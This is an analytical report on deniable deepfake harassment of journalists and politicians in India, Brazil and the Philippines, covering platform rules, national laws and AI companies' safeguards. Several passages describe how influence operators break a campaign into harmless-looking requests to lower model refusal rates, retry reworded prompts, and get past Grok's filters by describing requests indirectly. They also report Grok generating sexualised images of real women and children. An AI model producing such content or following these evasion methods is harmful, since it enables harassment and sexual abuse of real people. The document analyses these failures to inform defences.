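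One assumption is that voters start out knowing equally little about whom a group supports. Viewers get few clues from the name of an American group with a bland title. But Modi's supporters and critics can easily credit or blame him for a Facebook page named after one of his slogans, even if he has nothing to do with it. If politicians are protected because voters don't connect them to the group, fan pages should protect them less than American groups do, and could bring them blame for things they did not order.

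Applying these experiments to India, Brazil and the Philippines also assumes that party loyalty works the same way there. Jungherr and colleagues warn that strong partisan divisions may limit how far their results apply to less polarised democracies, and suggest that deceptive practices might provoke less of a backlash in some Asian democracies. In the Philippines, many voters are more loyal to a family than to a party, so a result about how much voters like a party may not apply to the Marcoses or Dutertes. Races with several serious candidates also make it harder to guess who is behind an attack, because an attack on one helps all the others.

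The American studies also concern politicians attacking one another. A journalist isn't on the ballot, so voters could decide that a governor behaved badly toward a journalist and still vote for the governor.

### An experiment on a fan-page chain

A direct test would use the invented case. Participants in each country would read that a degrading AI-generated clip of a journalist spread online after the journalist reported on the governor's road contracts. The governor would be fictional but belong to a real party, so that researchers could compare the party's supporters with its opponents. Each participant would be randomly assigned one of five versions to read.

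| Who posts the clip | What else participants learn |
|---|---|
| The governor's official account | Nothing |
| The head of the party's youth wing | Nothing |
| A fan page with no declared link to the governor | Nothing |
| The same fan page | A newspaper reports that a party donor paid the firm behind it |
| The same fan page | A newspaper publishes a message in which the chief of staff asks for the clip |

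The researchers would also vary whether the governor says nothing, denies any part in the clip, or names whoever posted it and tells supporters to stop. If the clip came from the official account, the denial would have to blame a junior worker, as the Assam BJP did.

Participants would first rate the governor and say how they would vote. They would then say who they thought was behind the clip. Asking this earlier would suggest a hidden sponsor, and Dowling and Wichowsky's explanation depends on what voters notice without prompting. Finally, participants would rate how responsible the governor was, from 0 to 10, and say whether they believed the journalist's report.

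Suppose that the researchers want to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the liar's dividend for written stories. With the usual 5% threshold for a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed for each version is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

Five versions would therefore need about 1,960 people in each country. That would be enough to compare the fan page with the official account, averaging over the governor's three responses. Testing whether a denial works better for the fan page than for the official account would mean comparing two differences, which needs about 784 people in each of four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all.

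If people blame the governor less when a fan page posts the clip, but blame the governor again once they learn about the payment, then exposing a politician's involvement can undo deniability. If they still don't blame the governor after learning about the chief of staff's message, they are excusing conduct they know about. The governor may also lose no support even when the official account posts the clip. That would match the findings of Jungherr and colleagues and suggest that politicians use fan pages mainly to avoid legal trouble or losing their accounts.

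Showing participants an abusive clip could upset them, and some might share it. A written description or a mild still image would be safer but would probably produce a weaker reaction. The researchers should avoid running the experiment during an election campaign and should tell participants afterwards that the case was fictional.

Researchers could also give the same five versions to working reporters and ask whether they would still pursue the story about the road contracts. If the fan page deters reporters as much as the official account does, but voters blame the governor less for it, the governor can intimidate the press and keep the voters' support. Few other designs could measure that benefit of implausible deniability directly.

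## What platforms can act on

A platform has more choices than a voter. If someone reported the invented clip of the journalist counting cash, Facebook could delete it, label it, show it to fewer people or stop paying the page that posted it. Facebook could also remove the whole network or announce who ran it. It would need proof of the governor's involvement only if it wanted to name the governor as responsible.

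### Six decisions and the proof each one needs

| Decision | What the platform has to establish | In the governor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | What the post shows and whom it targets | The clip shows a real person doing something that never happened |
| Label it | How someone made the file | The file carries a provenance mark, or the firm's video tool confirms making it |
| Cut reach or payments | What the page has posted before | The page keeps posting fakes of critics |
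| Remove the network | That the accounts work together and mislead people about who they are | The marketing firm runs about sixty accounts under false names |
| Name the operator | Who controls the accounts, with enough certainty to defend in public | Log-ins and payments lead to the firm |
| Name the politician | A payment, an instruction or a witness | The chief of staff asked for the clip in writing |

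A platform should require more confidence for actions that would do more harm if mistaken. If acting wrongly does C units of harm and wrongly doing nothing does B units, acting is the better choice once the chance of being right exceeds C / (B + C). For example, if wrongly freezing a page's income for a week does half as much harm as continuing to pay for abuse, the platform should freeze it once it is about 33% confident that the page is abusive. If wrongly naming a politician before an election does nineteen times as much harm as staying silent about a guilty one, the platform should be 95% confident of the politician's guilt. These ratios are invented for illustration.

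Not knowing who sponsored fake accounts is therefore a poor reason to leave them running. Facebook removed the Brazilian network in 2020 without evidence that any politician had directed it, and Sophie Zhang wanted it to do the same to the accounts boosting an Indian member of parliament. A platform that deletes a clip should still keep a copy and the account records, because police or a court may later need them to find out who paid.

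### Rules on coordinated accounts and fan pages

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers networks of fake accounts, pages or groups that the same people control and use to deceive. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the more serious version, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. The marketing firm's sixty accounts would probably qualify, but the governor's real supporters would not, however closely they worked together.

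The fan page itself is harder to classify. Meta used to forbid people from concealing a page's purpose by misleading users about who owned or controlled it. A later version of the policy still prohibited using fake assets to deceive people about an asset's "ownership or control network". According to its change log, Meta has since deleted both provisions, along with a separate category for operations attributable to a government, but kept the category for foreign interference. Meta may only have wanted a shorter text, since a government network built on fake accounts still breaks the general rule. But a page run by one genuine administrator for an undisclosed client now breaks the rules less clearly than before.

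In 2021 Facebook said it would treat groups of real accounts that break its rules together much like troll farms (Robertson, *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms*). Its current policy on inauthentic behaviour contains no such category.

X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy has more explicit rules for fan accounts. An account that depicts someone else must carry a parody, commentary or fan label, use a different profile picture, and put a word such as "fan" in its description and at the start of its name. These rules might not apply to a page of pro-governor news that doesn't present itself as the governor. X allows a social media manager to run accounts for a client, and allows people to coordinate "authentically" for or against a cause. It forbids paying others to inflate likes, replies or reposts. That would cover the bonuses that influencers in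 Manila described, but X can't see cash or favours exchanged off the platform.

TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) allowed fan accounts that disclosed their status in the account name. It also banned "covert influence operations", defined as attempts to sway public opinion while misleading people about an account's identity, origin, location, popularity or purpose. That ban could have covered a commercial page posing as a fan's hobby, since such a page misleads people about its purpose. TikTok has replaced that text more than once, and its latest guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026).

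The rules on coordination at Meta and X do not cover real volunteers and only partly cover undeclared fan pages. The rules on threats, harassment and sexual images still apply to every user, so a platform can take down a volunteer's abusive post without asking whether anyone organised the volunteer.

### Rules on synthetic media and public figures

Meta's Community Standards cover AI-generated content, according to its *Policies* page. Meta may label altered material that is especially likely to mislead the public about an important issue, and may reduce the reach of accounts that repeatedly share certain kinds of misinformation. X prohibits fabricated media shared as authentic if it could cause serious harm or widespread confusion, but allows people to share such media when it deceives nobody.

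TikTok's 2025 wording was the strictest. Social Media Today quotes it as banning content that is "misleading about matters of public importance or harmful to individuals", even when it is labeled. In 2023, TikTok had barred all synthetic media of private adults. It allowed more for politicians and celebrities, but not fake endorsements or abuse.

YouTube relies mainly on disclosure. Under its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* policy, creators must declare realistic AI content, such as a video of a public figure stealing something they did not steal. In March 2026, YouTube gave a pilot group of politicians and journalists access to its likeness detection tool, which looks for videos that use a person's face. According to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), participants verify themselves with a government ID and a video selfie. They can ask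 YouTube to remove a video, but YouTube allows parody and satire and does not guarantee removal.

The table applies these rules to two versions of the attack on the journalist.

| Platform | Realistic clip | Openly fake, degrading cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A label, if the risk of misleading the public is high enough | No label needed; general rules on abuse apply |
| X | Prohibited if it could cause serious harm or widespread confusion | Outside the synthetic media rule if it deceives nobody |
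| TikTok (2025 wording) | Prohibited, even with a label | Prohibited if it harms the person |
| YouTube | Creator must disclose; the journalist can request removal | No disclosure needed; may count as satire |

A rule against deception would not cover the cartoon, although experiments suggest that fakes can hurt their targets even when viewers know they are fake. The platforms would have to rely on their harassment rules instead. They have enforced their hate speech rules weakly in India, where they removed only one of 187 anti-Muslim posts that researchers reported.

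Payment rules have a similar weakness. YouTube says that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's audience or earnings, but creators who repeatedly fail to disclose it can lose access to its payment programme. A page that labels a cruel video may therefore keep its income, unless the video breaks another rule. In March 2026 X began suspending creators from its payments for 90 days if they posted unlabelled AI videos of armed conflict (404 Media, *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage*, 2026). The posts stay up, and the measure does not cover abuse of journalists.

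TikTok has come closest to targeting political content mills. It announced tests of a system for detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). Such a system could cut off the income of an operator like Twinmark, which started without a client. It would be less effective against a page that posts one carefully made attack a month.

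### India's three-hour deadline

India amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. The amendments extend platforms' existing duties on unlawful content to AI-generated material (Bar and Bench, *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content*, 2026). Platforms must also label synthetic content and attach provenance information to it (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*).

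In India, platforms now have three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, down from 36. The deadline is two hours for complaints about intimate images, nudity or impersonation, according to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Pramod Kumar Singh, 2026). The two-hour deadline could help a woman whose face someone has put into pornography, and she does not have to know who made the video or who paid for it. The rules exclude routine good-faith edits.

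The main problem is that they give a platform with three hours to decide on a doubtful order a strong legal reason to delete the post. Indian law gives platforms "safe harbour", meaning protection from liability for what their users post. A platform may lose this protection if it ignores the rules, while Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code* notes that removing content to comply with them does not put the protection at risk.

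Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the national government order platforms to block content, and Section 79(3)(b) lets government agencies, including state police, notify a platform that a post is unlawful. The national government also runs SAHYOG, a portal that centralises removal notices. X has resisted joining it, and in August 2026 asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

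### The opposition's complaints and the government's reply

On 19 February 2026, the day before the new rules took effect, Supriya Shrinate of the Congress party said that platforms had deleted nine of the party's AI-generated videos in six weeks. According to Indian National Congress' *Modi govt's hypocrisy on AI* (2026), the removal orders came from the national IT ministry or from police in Bihar, Rajasthan, Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra, all states governed by the BJP or its allies. Shrinate called the videos political satire and said that each carried an "AI Generated Video" notice throughout. This is the party's own account, and it doesn't establish that all nine were harmless, since a labelled video can still be abusive.

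Journalists have similar complaints. Ashwine Kumar Singh's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (2026) describes two police notices against posts by the freelance reporter Sachin Gupta. One post showed a Hindu nationalist activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary. Gupta says that inspectors sent the notices and that senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about them. He argues that the government should act against the people who make hateful speeches, not those who report them.

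Meta restricted more than 41,000 pieces of content in India between July and December 2025, nearly triple the number a year earlier. That total covers restrictions of every kind, so it doesn't measure political censorship. The rise also came before the February rules, so their three-hour deadline cannot explain it.

More recent complaints concern automatic blocking. Rule 4(4) requires large platforms to find and remove material "exactly identical in content" to posts already blocked. Manu Jain, who runs social media for the Congress party's youth wing, has asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the rule. *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (webindia123, 2026) reports his allegation that Meta used Rahul Gandhi's name and photograph as keywords for blocking. The affected posts included a wedding invitation to Gandhi, birthday wishes and an item about his lecture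 at the University of Chicago, which Meta blocked and restored on the same day.

A wedding invitation is unlikely to be an exact copy of a banned post, so if Jain's examples are representative, Meta's system probably went beyond what the rule requires. The cause could be clumsy software rather than a political instruction, as the quick restoration of the Chicago post suggests. Jain has asked the court to make the government and Meta disclose the orders and matching criteria, either of which would help settle the question. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) has also petitioned the court over two restricted reels about Supreme Court proceedings. On 19 November the court issued notice on that petition, which requires the other side to respond.

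The government defends the rules as a response to deepfakes. In an official statement covered by IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), it presented the three-hour limit together with new detection tools and labelling duties, and officials have argued that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. That is a fair argument for a short deadline, since the invented clip of the journalist did most of its damage overnight, but it doesn't justify secrecy or letting an inspector decide what is unlawful.

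On 2 December the government advised platforms to share takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover Section 69A orders, one of the two powers that Congress complained about.

Platforms should treat police notices and court orders differently. The order for Congress to remove its video of Modi's late mother, for example, came from the Patna High Court, not a police inspector. Other parties have also silenced critics when they had the power to, as the AAP did with copyright claims against journalists in Punjab. A safeguard that protects only the current opposition would therefore fail when another party takes power.

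### Brazil's rules and the October election

Brazilian law long protected platforms from liability for most users' posts unless they disobeyed a court order. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that platforms can be liable for some unlawful posts after a private complaint. The court also presumes they are responsible for unlawful content in paid promotion or bot networks. Liability for offences against a person's honour, such as defamation, still generally requires a court order. The ruling may therefore do little for a journalist accused of taking bribes in a fake clip unless someone paid to promote the clip or used bots to spread it. Dias notes that Kassio Nunes Marques, who presided over the electoral court in 2026, voted in the minority to keep the old protection.

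The Superior Electoral Court has its own rules for campaigns. In March 2026 it banned altered images and voices of candidates or public figures on social media from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also banned nude or pornographic montages of female candidates, as Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reports. The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps* lists further provisions:

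- Campaigns must label AI-made material.
- Candidates who use deepfakes risk losing their registration or their seat.
- Platforms share liability if they do not remove illegal content immediately after notification.
- A judge may require whoever published disputed material to prove that it is genuine.

Reversing the burden of proof helps people defamed by a fake, but it can also help a politician dismiss a real recording. A local reporter who publishes a leaked conversation might have to prove within days that it is real. In Fortaleza in 2024, an analysis of the recording that André Fernandes called a deepfake was inconclusive. Under this rule, a publisher might have lost even if the recording was real.

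The court defined "deepfake" only in September, after the official campaign had begun. By five votes to two, it defined the term as realistic synthetic content that creates or alters the image, voice or speech of "any living, deceased or fictional person", as AP (2026) reported. By including fictional people, the definition appears to cover Dona Maria, the invented grandmother who attacks Lula. In May, lawyers disagreed about whether she was a deepfake, since she imitates no real person. Daniel Cristiano dos Santos could still argue that his videos are not political advertising, but judges could settle that without deciding whether anyone in the Bolsonaro camp was involved. A crude cartoon of a candidate would probably fall outside the definition because it isn't realistic.

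On the same day, the court did not penalize Flávio Bolsonaro for the AI version of his father, because the party convention where it appeared was private and took place before he was officially a candidate. A campaign could use this opening to show a fake at a closed event, let supporters film and spread it, and deny responsibility.

The rules seem to have worked better on campaigns than on everyone else, since ordinary users posted nearly all the deepfakes that Lupa found. But there is no comparable count from before the rules, so campaigns may have been cautious for other reasons. Campaigns were less careful about following the labelling requirement.

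The electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser told Dias that nobody may use deepfakes in an election, whether or not they belong to a campaign, so in theory the ban covers fan pages. In practice, a court has to find the page's owner or settle for ordering the platform to remove the post, as it did with the satire page that targeted Flávio. Neisser also criticised the March rules for leaving out the companies that build AI tools, and other experts told The Rio Times that the position of WhatsApp and Telegram was unclear. Much of Brazil's political material circulates on those apps, where the platforms' moderators see little of it.

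### Hearings and pending bills in the Philippines

Philippine authorities were still asking for a dedicated law in 2026. At a Senate hearing on 11 February, Senator Raffy Tulfo told Meta to remove a deepfake of President Marcos that had reportedly been online since 2 February. The Manila Times' *Meta pressed to remove deepfake post vs Marcos* (2026) reports that Meta's representatives said they had removed the links the government had reported through a special channel and would look for copies. Tulfo insisted that the post was still visible. Marcos has endorsed an anti-fake-news bill as a priority.

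In May the National Bureau of Investigation, the Philippines' main investigative agency, asked Congress for a law against troll farms and AI deepfakes. Its director, Melvin Matibag, said the bureau had worked with Meta to take down more than 2,000 allegedly fake accounts. The national police chief, Jose Melencio Nartatez, supported the request, arguing that cybercrime and libel laws were often insufficient for large AI-assisted operations. According to the Inquirer's *Deepfakes, online harassment are public order concerns* (2026), he also said such operations could threaten "institutional credibility".

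That phrase should worry critics of the police. A sponsor may be part of the state, and in 2020 Meta removed a network with links to the Philippine military and police. A bill that let those institutions decide which accounts are troll operations could protect their supporters and silence people who accuse them of abuses. Matibag's total is also hard to assess, because the Inquirer doesn't break it down by political camp or explain how the bureau judged the accounts fake. A safer law would let victims apply to a judge, require officials to publish their requests, and cover harassment by state employees.

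Access to platforms is already unequal. The government could report a fake of the president through a direct channel. Sheerah Escudero, the drug war victim's sister, had no such channel, and Meta rejected her impersonation complaint. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that journalists and activists need a channel at least as fast as the one officials use.

### Telling satire from abuse

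Short deadlines make satire harder to protect. Pramod Kumar Singh reports concern that platforms will rely on automated systems that cannot distinguish a deepfake from parody in the time available. Platforms already depend heavily on automation. TikTok (2025) said automation identified and took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its guidelines.

Knowing the sponsor would not help much with this distinction, because a governor's party can pay for a harmless joke and an unpaid supporter can post a rape threat. It is more useful for moderators to ask whether viewers would take the scene as real, whether it sexualises or threatens the target, and how much power the target has. An openly fake video of the governor juggling road contracts should stay up, even if a rival paid for it. A cartoon of the journalist naked should come down because it sexualises the target, even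 if every viewer knows it is fake.

Depictions of violence against politicians are harder to judge. The Punjab BJP's AI video of a parent slapping Bhagwant Mann probably convinced few viewers that the slap had happened, and politicians should expect rough mockery. But the video showed a real person being hit. Reducing its reach would have been a reasonable compromise, and platforms should apply the same rule to a party whether it is in government or opposition.

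Journalists don't fit easily into rules about public figures. Some got access to YouTube's detection tool because they were treated as public figures, but the same status could reduce their protection on other platforms that allow cruder attacks on public figures than on private people. The journalist in the invented case has a readership but no press office, party or police force, so a platform should give them access to detection tools while still protecting them as strongly as a private person.

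### Independent review when a case involves a politician

Platforms could send such cases to reviewers who don't handle government relations. Zhang's description of how Facebook treated accounts linked to different Indian parties supports this idea, because a company that wants a government's goodwill has a reason to hesitate before acting against the ruling party. Independent review would also make it easier to defend a decision that goes against an opposition politician, who may otherwise suspect that the company acted to please the ruling party.

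But an extra review can protect politicians, as the hesitation over Facebook's cross-check tags in Zhang's case suggests. A new review should therefore have a deadline, perhaps seven days, and cover only the politician's own account and any public statement about the politician. Moderators should remove threats, fake accounts and sexual images in the meantime. Reviewers would still see only the records the company gave them, so they could correct a biased decision more easily than a poor investigation.

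### Declared administrators for large political pages

A second proposal is to make large political pages declare who runs them. This would address a problem for PressOne.PH and NewsMeter, which found matching pages but could not identify the owners. Platforms already have some of this information because they have to pay the pages that earn money. A declaration rule would also let them remove a page for a false declaration without proving anything about a politician.

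Governments could use the same information against critics. A page that satirises a chief minister may need anonymity more than a page that praises one. In India, right-wing users published the personal details of young women who had joined the protests in Delhi. Even a private register would be open to court orders and police pressure. Operators can also evade the rule by paying someone to act as administrator, or by presenting a political page as entertainment, as many Philippine vloggers did.

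The evidence supports a narrower disclosure rule. Platforms could require any page that has more than a certain number of followers, say 100,000, and that earns money or buys advertisements to state publicly whether a company, party or public office pays for its work. Platforms would check identities privately and would not publish individuals' names. The rule would not catch a donor who pays in cash, but the marketing firm in the governor's case would have to either admit that it had a client or make a false statement and risk losing the page.

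### Researcher access to data

Outside access has the best record of the three proposals. With early access to the Brazilian network in 2020, DFRLab found links to politicians' staff that Facebook had not mentioned, but it could not finish checking accounts that were already gone. Meta now gives qualified researchers data from networks it has removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, through an archive in its Content Library. As of Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), its latest public report on such threats was from 11 March.

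Researchers with access to platform data could expose real supporters whom a platform had wrongly flagged, and a partisan group could use the data to compile lists of opponents. Vetting, a ban on publishing private people's names and a right of reply would reduce those risks. Researchers can also do useful work without private messages. Account creation dates, past page names, each administrator's country and a code showing which accounts shared a device would help them distinguish accounts that copy each other from accounts under common control, without revealing who anyone is.

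The archive's bigger gap is that it covers only networks Meta removed, so researchers cannot use it to study cases in which Meta decided to do nothing. If Meta also gave them anonymised files on networks that its investigators had recommended removing but managers had left online, researchers could compare how the company treated governing and opposition parties.

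## What AI companies can act on

A platform can deal with an abusive clip only after someone has posted it, but the company whose AI tool is asked to make the clip can refuse the request. The company also has records of its customers, so it can later look for those who request abusive content in bulk and ban their accounts. It can also mark the files its tools produce, warn platforms and publish what it finds.

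### What the companies' rules forbid

Five large AI companies publish rules for their customers that agree on most of the worst abuse but differ widely on politics. The table draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers one of Meta's downloadable models. The last row is the current policy of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

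| Company | Harassment | Intimate fakes | Real people | Political campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbids it, along with defamation | Forbids them | Forbids using a likeness without consent where it could confuse people about what is authentic | Forbids mass-produced campaign messages |
| Google | Forbids it, including insults | Forbids them | Forbids undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | No ban, but forbids deceptive claims about democratic processes |
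| Anthropic | Forbids it, including coordinating it | Forbids them, and tools that make them | Forbids deceptive impersonation; allows disclosed parody | Allows it, unless it deceives people or hides its sponsor |
| Meta (Llama 3) | Forbids it | No separate rule | Forbids defamatory images and impersonation without consent | No rule |
| SpaceXSI | Forbids "abusive" activity, such as stalking | Forbids them, including undressing real people | Forbids defamatory depictions and showing people in a false light | No rule |

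These rules cover more than the platforms' rules on synthetic media do. An openly fake cartoon that humiliates the invented journalist would deceive nobody but would break Anthropic's ban on humiliating people and Google's ban on insulting them. Read literally, the same bans would cover a rude cartoon of the governor. Google says it may make exceptions for artistic work, so the outcome depends on the company's judgement.

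OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* are unusual because they apply to everyone. They define campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to write an internal memo or edit a speech that a person will give, but nobody may use it to mass-produce posts, comments or targeted messages, even if a person checks each one before it goes out. OpenAI can therefore act against a fan page's operator without finding out whether a politician is paying. However, small parties that can't afford writers lose a cheap way to compete with rich ones. The restrictions also protect candidates better than journalists, because a clip attacking a reporter doesn't count as campaigning against a candidate. The reporter would have to rely on the rules about harassment and likeness.

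Anthropic's policy comes closest to describing a deniable amplification chain. It forbids users to hide who is sponsoring content meant to influence public opinion, to spread content through accounts that only look independent, or to sell such services. A firm that pitched fake supporters to politicians, as OpenAI says a Manila marketing firm did in the "High Five" case, would break the rule against selling these services. But Anthropic cannot directly tell whether a paragraph praising a governor will be published with the sponsor's name.

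### Refusing a request and noticing a campaign

Refusals work best when a single request is plainly abusive. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of two Claude models on 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that followed the tactics of an influence operation step by step, Opus 4.7's rate fell to 94% and Sonnet 4.6's to 90%. One likely reason is that each step in a campaign can look harmless. A user might ask for themes, then for the voices of a teacher and a taxi driver, then for twenty comments from each.

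An operator can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 46% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a similar one. Someone who rewords the same abusive request ten times is also easier to notice, and Anthropic adds monitoring once a model is in public use.

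To notice a campaign, a company has to look at an account's requests together. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, both probably in China. One asked for set numbers of short comments in a colloquial tone. The other asked for code to automate log-ins on several social media platforms and for help sorting lists of usernames and links. ChatGPT refused one group's requests for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but still gave that group comments and images on other subjects.

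Bulk orders are stronger evidence of harassment when they come with invented personas and tools for running many accounts, because an honest advertising agency might also want fifty captions in an afternoon. For sexualised images, a company could count how many real people's photographs an account has tried to alter, including refused attempts. One refused request might be a mistake, but thirty requests involving thirty women would be hard to explain innocently.

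Companies then have to decide how harshly to respond. Google notifies users when it confirms a violation and may restrict their accounts after repeated violations, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Both Google and OpenAI let users appeal. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers violations of every kind, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, so it is a poor measure of political abuse.

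### How provenance marks work

If a request gets through, the company can still make the file traceable. There are three main kinds of provenance mark:

| Mark | How it works | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | The tool prints a logo or a notice on the picture | Cropping or simple editing |
| Signed metadata | The tool attaches a record of who made the file and how | Screenshots, resizing, changes of format, and some uploads and downloads |
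| Invisible watermark | The tool makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound that only a detector can find | Heavy alteration, though it can survive screenshots |

To produce signed metadata, the tool calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key that only the company holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the record came from that company and that nobody has changed the file since. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), sets the common standard. A forger can't easily fake the signature but can delete the record.

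OpenAI now uses both hidden marks because metadata holds more information, while a watermark is more durable, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July.

If the marketing firm's editor sent the clip of the journalist to the fan page through a messaging app, and a supporter then recorded it from a phone screen and posted the recording, the metadata would be lost, perhaps as early as the first message. The watermark might survive. Fact-checkers found one in the video of invented Filipino students after it had spread on Facebook.

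OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks files for its marks. Finding a mark is strong evidence that an OpenAI tool made or edited the file, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it didn't. For example, if a company's tool made half of the suspicious images that people submit, and its marks survive in 80% of those, the checker would find marks in 40 out of 100 images. The company's tool would still have made 10 of the other 60, or about 17%, and another company's tool could have made many of the rest. OpenAI therefore draws no conclusion when its checker finds nothing.

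Marks can also mislead people about genuine material. If a newspaper uses an AI tool to brighten a real video, the tool may add a watermark, and a politician could point to it and call the whole recording fake. A checker should therefore show which part of a file carries a mark, as Google's detector did with the students' video.

### From a file to an account

A provenance mark shows which company's tool made a file, not which customer used the tool or who asked them to. The company may be able to find the customer in its own records. People can use a Google complaint form if someone has altered their likeness with the image and video tools in its Gemini app. They upload the file, and an automated system checks whether Google's AI made it. If it did, they take a selfie to prove their identity. If Google upholds the complaint, it may block or restrict the account that generated the likeness,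 which implies that it can match at least some files to accounts.

The invented clip lasts twenty seconds, within the form's limits of 4 to 60 seconds. If the editor had used Gemini, Google could look for the time of the request, the photographs the editor uploaded and the payment details on the account. It could also check whether the same account had made fakes of other reporters. These details could lead investigators to the marketing firm within hours, though probably not to the governor's chief of staff.

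The journalist would learn little from the complaint, because Google doesn't report the progress of its investigation. The form can't be used to request a removal and doesn't accept audio files. It also works only with a personal Google account, so a newsroom can't use a work account to complain on a reporter's behalf. Google should at least tell the complainant whether it found a match and keep the records long enough for a court to request them. Giving the complainant the customer's name directly would be riskier, since a politician could use the same form to identify a satirist.

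If an AI company bans an account for making abusive fakes, it could also send platforms digital fingerprints of the files, without naming the customer, so that platforms could search for copies. Watermarks would help platforms find altered versions. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI offers to work with platforms that want to use provenance marks when deciding which civic content to recommend. A platform should treat a mark as a reason to look more closely, because demoting everything with a mark would bury honest, labelled satire and reward people who remove the marks.

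### Grok and the problem of owning both the tool and the platform

Grok works inside X, so the same company could see the request, the image and the audience. Around New Year 2026, X users began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. One stranger could make a degrading image and publish it in a single step, often where the woman would see it. In the chain that attacked the invented journalist, an editor, a fan page and several hundred accounts did this work.

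Some of the images showed children. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that these images apparently broke xAI's own policy and later came down. The explanation given on Grok's account was "lapses in safeguards", according to Asianet Newsable's *Grok Attributes Surge in Sexual Images to Lapse in Safeguards*. The chatbot generates such statements itself, so this is poor evidence of what went wrong inside xAI. The company's representatives did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

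The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these totals from a sample of 20,000 images and counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, along with more explicit ones.

Governments in all three countries intervened in January. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done. The Philippines blocked Grok and restored access about a week later, after the company promised changes. Brazil's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and consumer protection office told the company to stop Grok from producing such images. None of these steps required a government to find out who had asked for a particular image or why.

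xAI first restricted image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, and that the block applied to subscribers too, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. An earlier version of the xAI policy banned pornographic depictions of people, which left room to argue that a bikini was allowed. The version that took effect in August explicitly forbids undressing real people or placing them in a sexual context.

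In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported findings by the magazine WIRED that such images were still available despite the block. Users often got around the filters by describing what they wanted indirectly.

Clarice Tavares, research director of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, argues in Global Voices' *A warning on how AI and deepfakes can become an 'excessive risk'* (2026) that Grok's place inside a social network helped the images spread. Owning both the tool and the platform also creates a conflict of interest, because images that outrage people keep them on the site. But it gives the company better evidence than anyone else has. X could connect each request to an account and follow the image as others reposted it, without asking another company for records.

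Meta had a smaller version of the same problem in July 2026, when its new Muse Image tool let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. Meta did not notify the people pictured, who had to opt out in advance, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Journalists often keep their accounts public for work, so anyone who wanted to mock them could have used the tool on most of them. OECD's *Meta Withdraws AI Tool Over Instagram Photo Privacy Backlash* (2026) reports that Meta withdrew the feature within days. Meta's invisible watermark, Content Seal, survives cropping and screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive* (2026). It could have helped Meta find an abusive picture afterwards, but asking for consent first would have prevented many such pictures.

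### How threat reports name operators and clients

When AI companies publish reports on banned accounts, they describe operators and clients in very different ways:

| Case | Operator | Client |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High Five", 2025 | A named Philippine marketing firm | A "presumed current client", not named |
| OpenAI, "Data Center Bandwagon", 2026 | "Likely" a team at a private Chinese technology company, not named | Provincial governments in China, not named |
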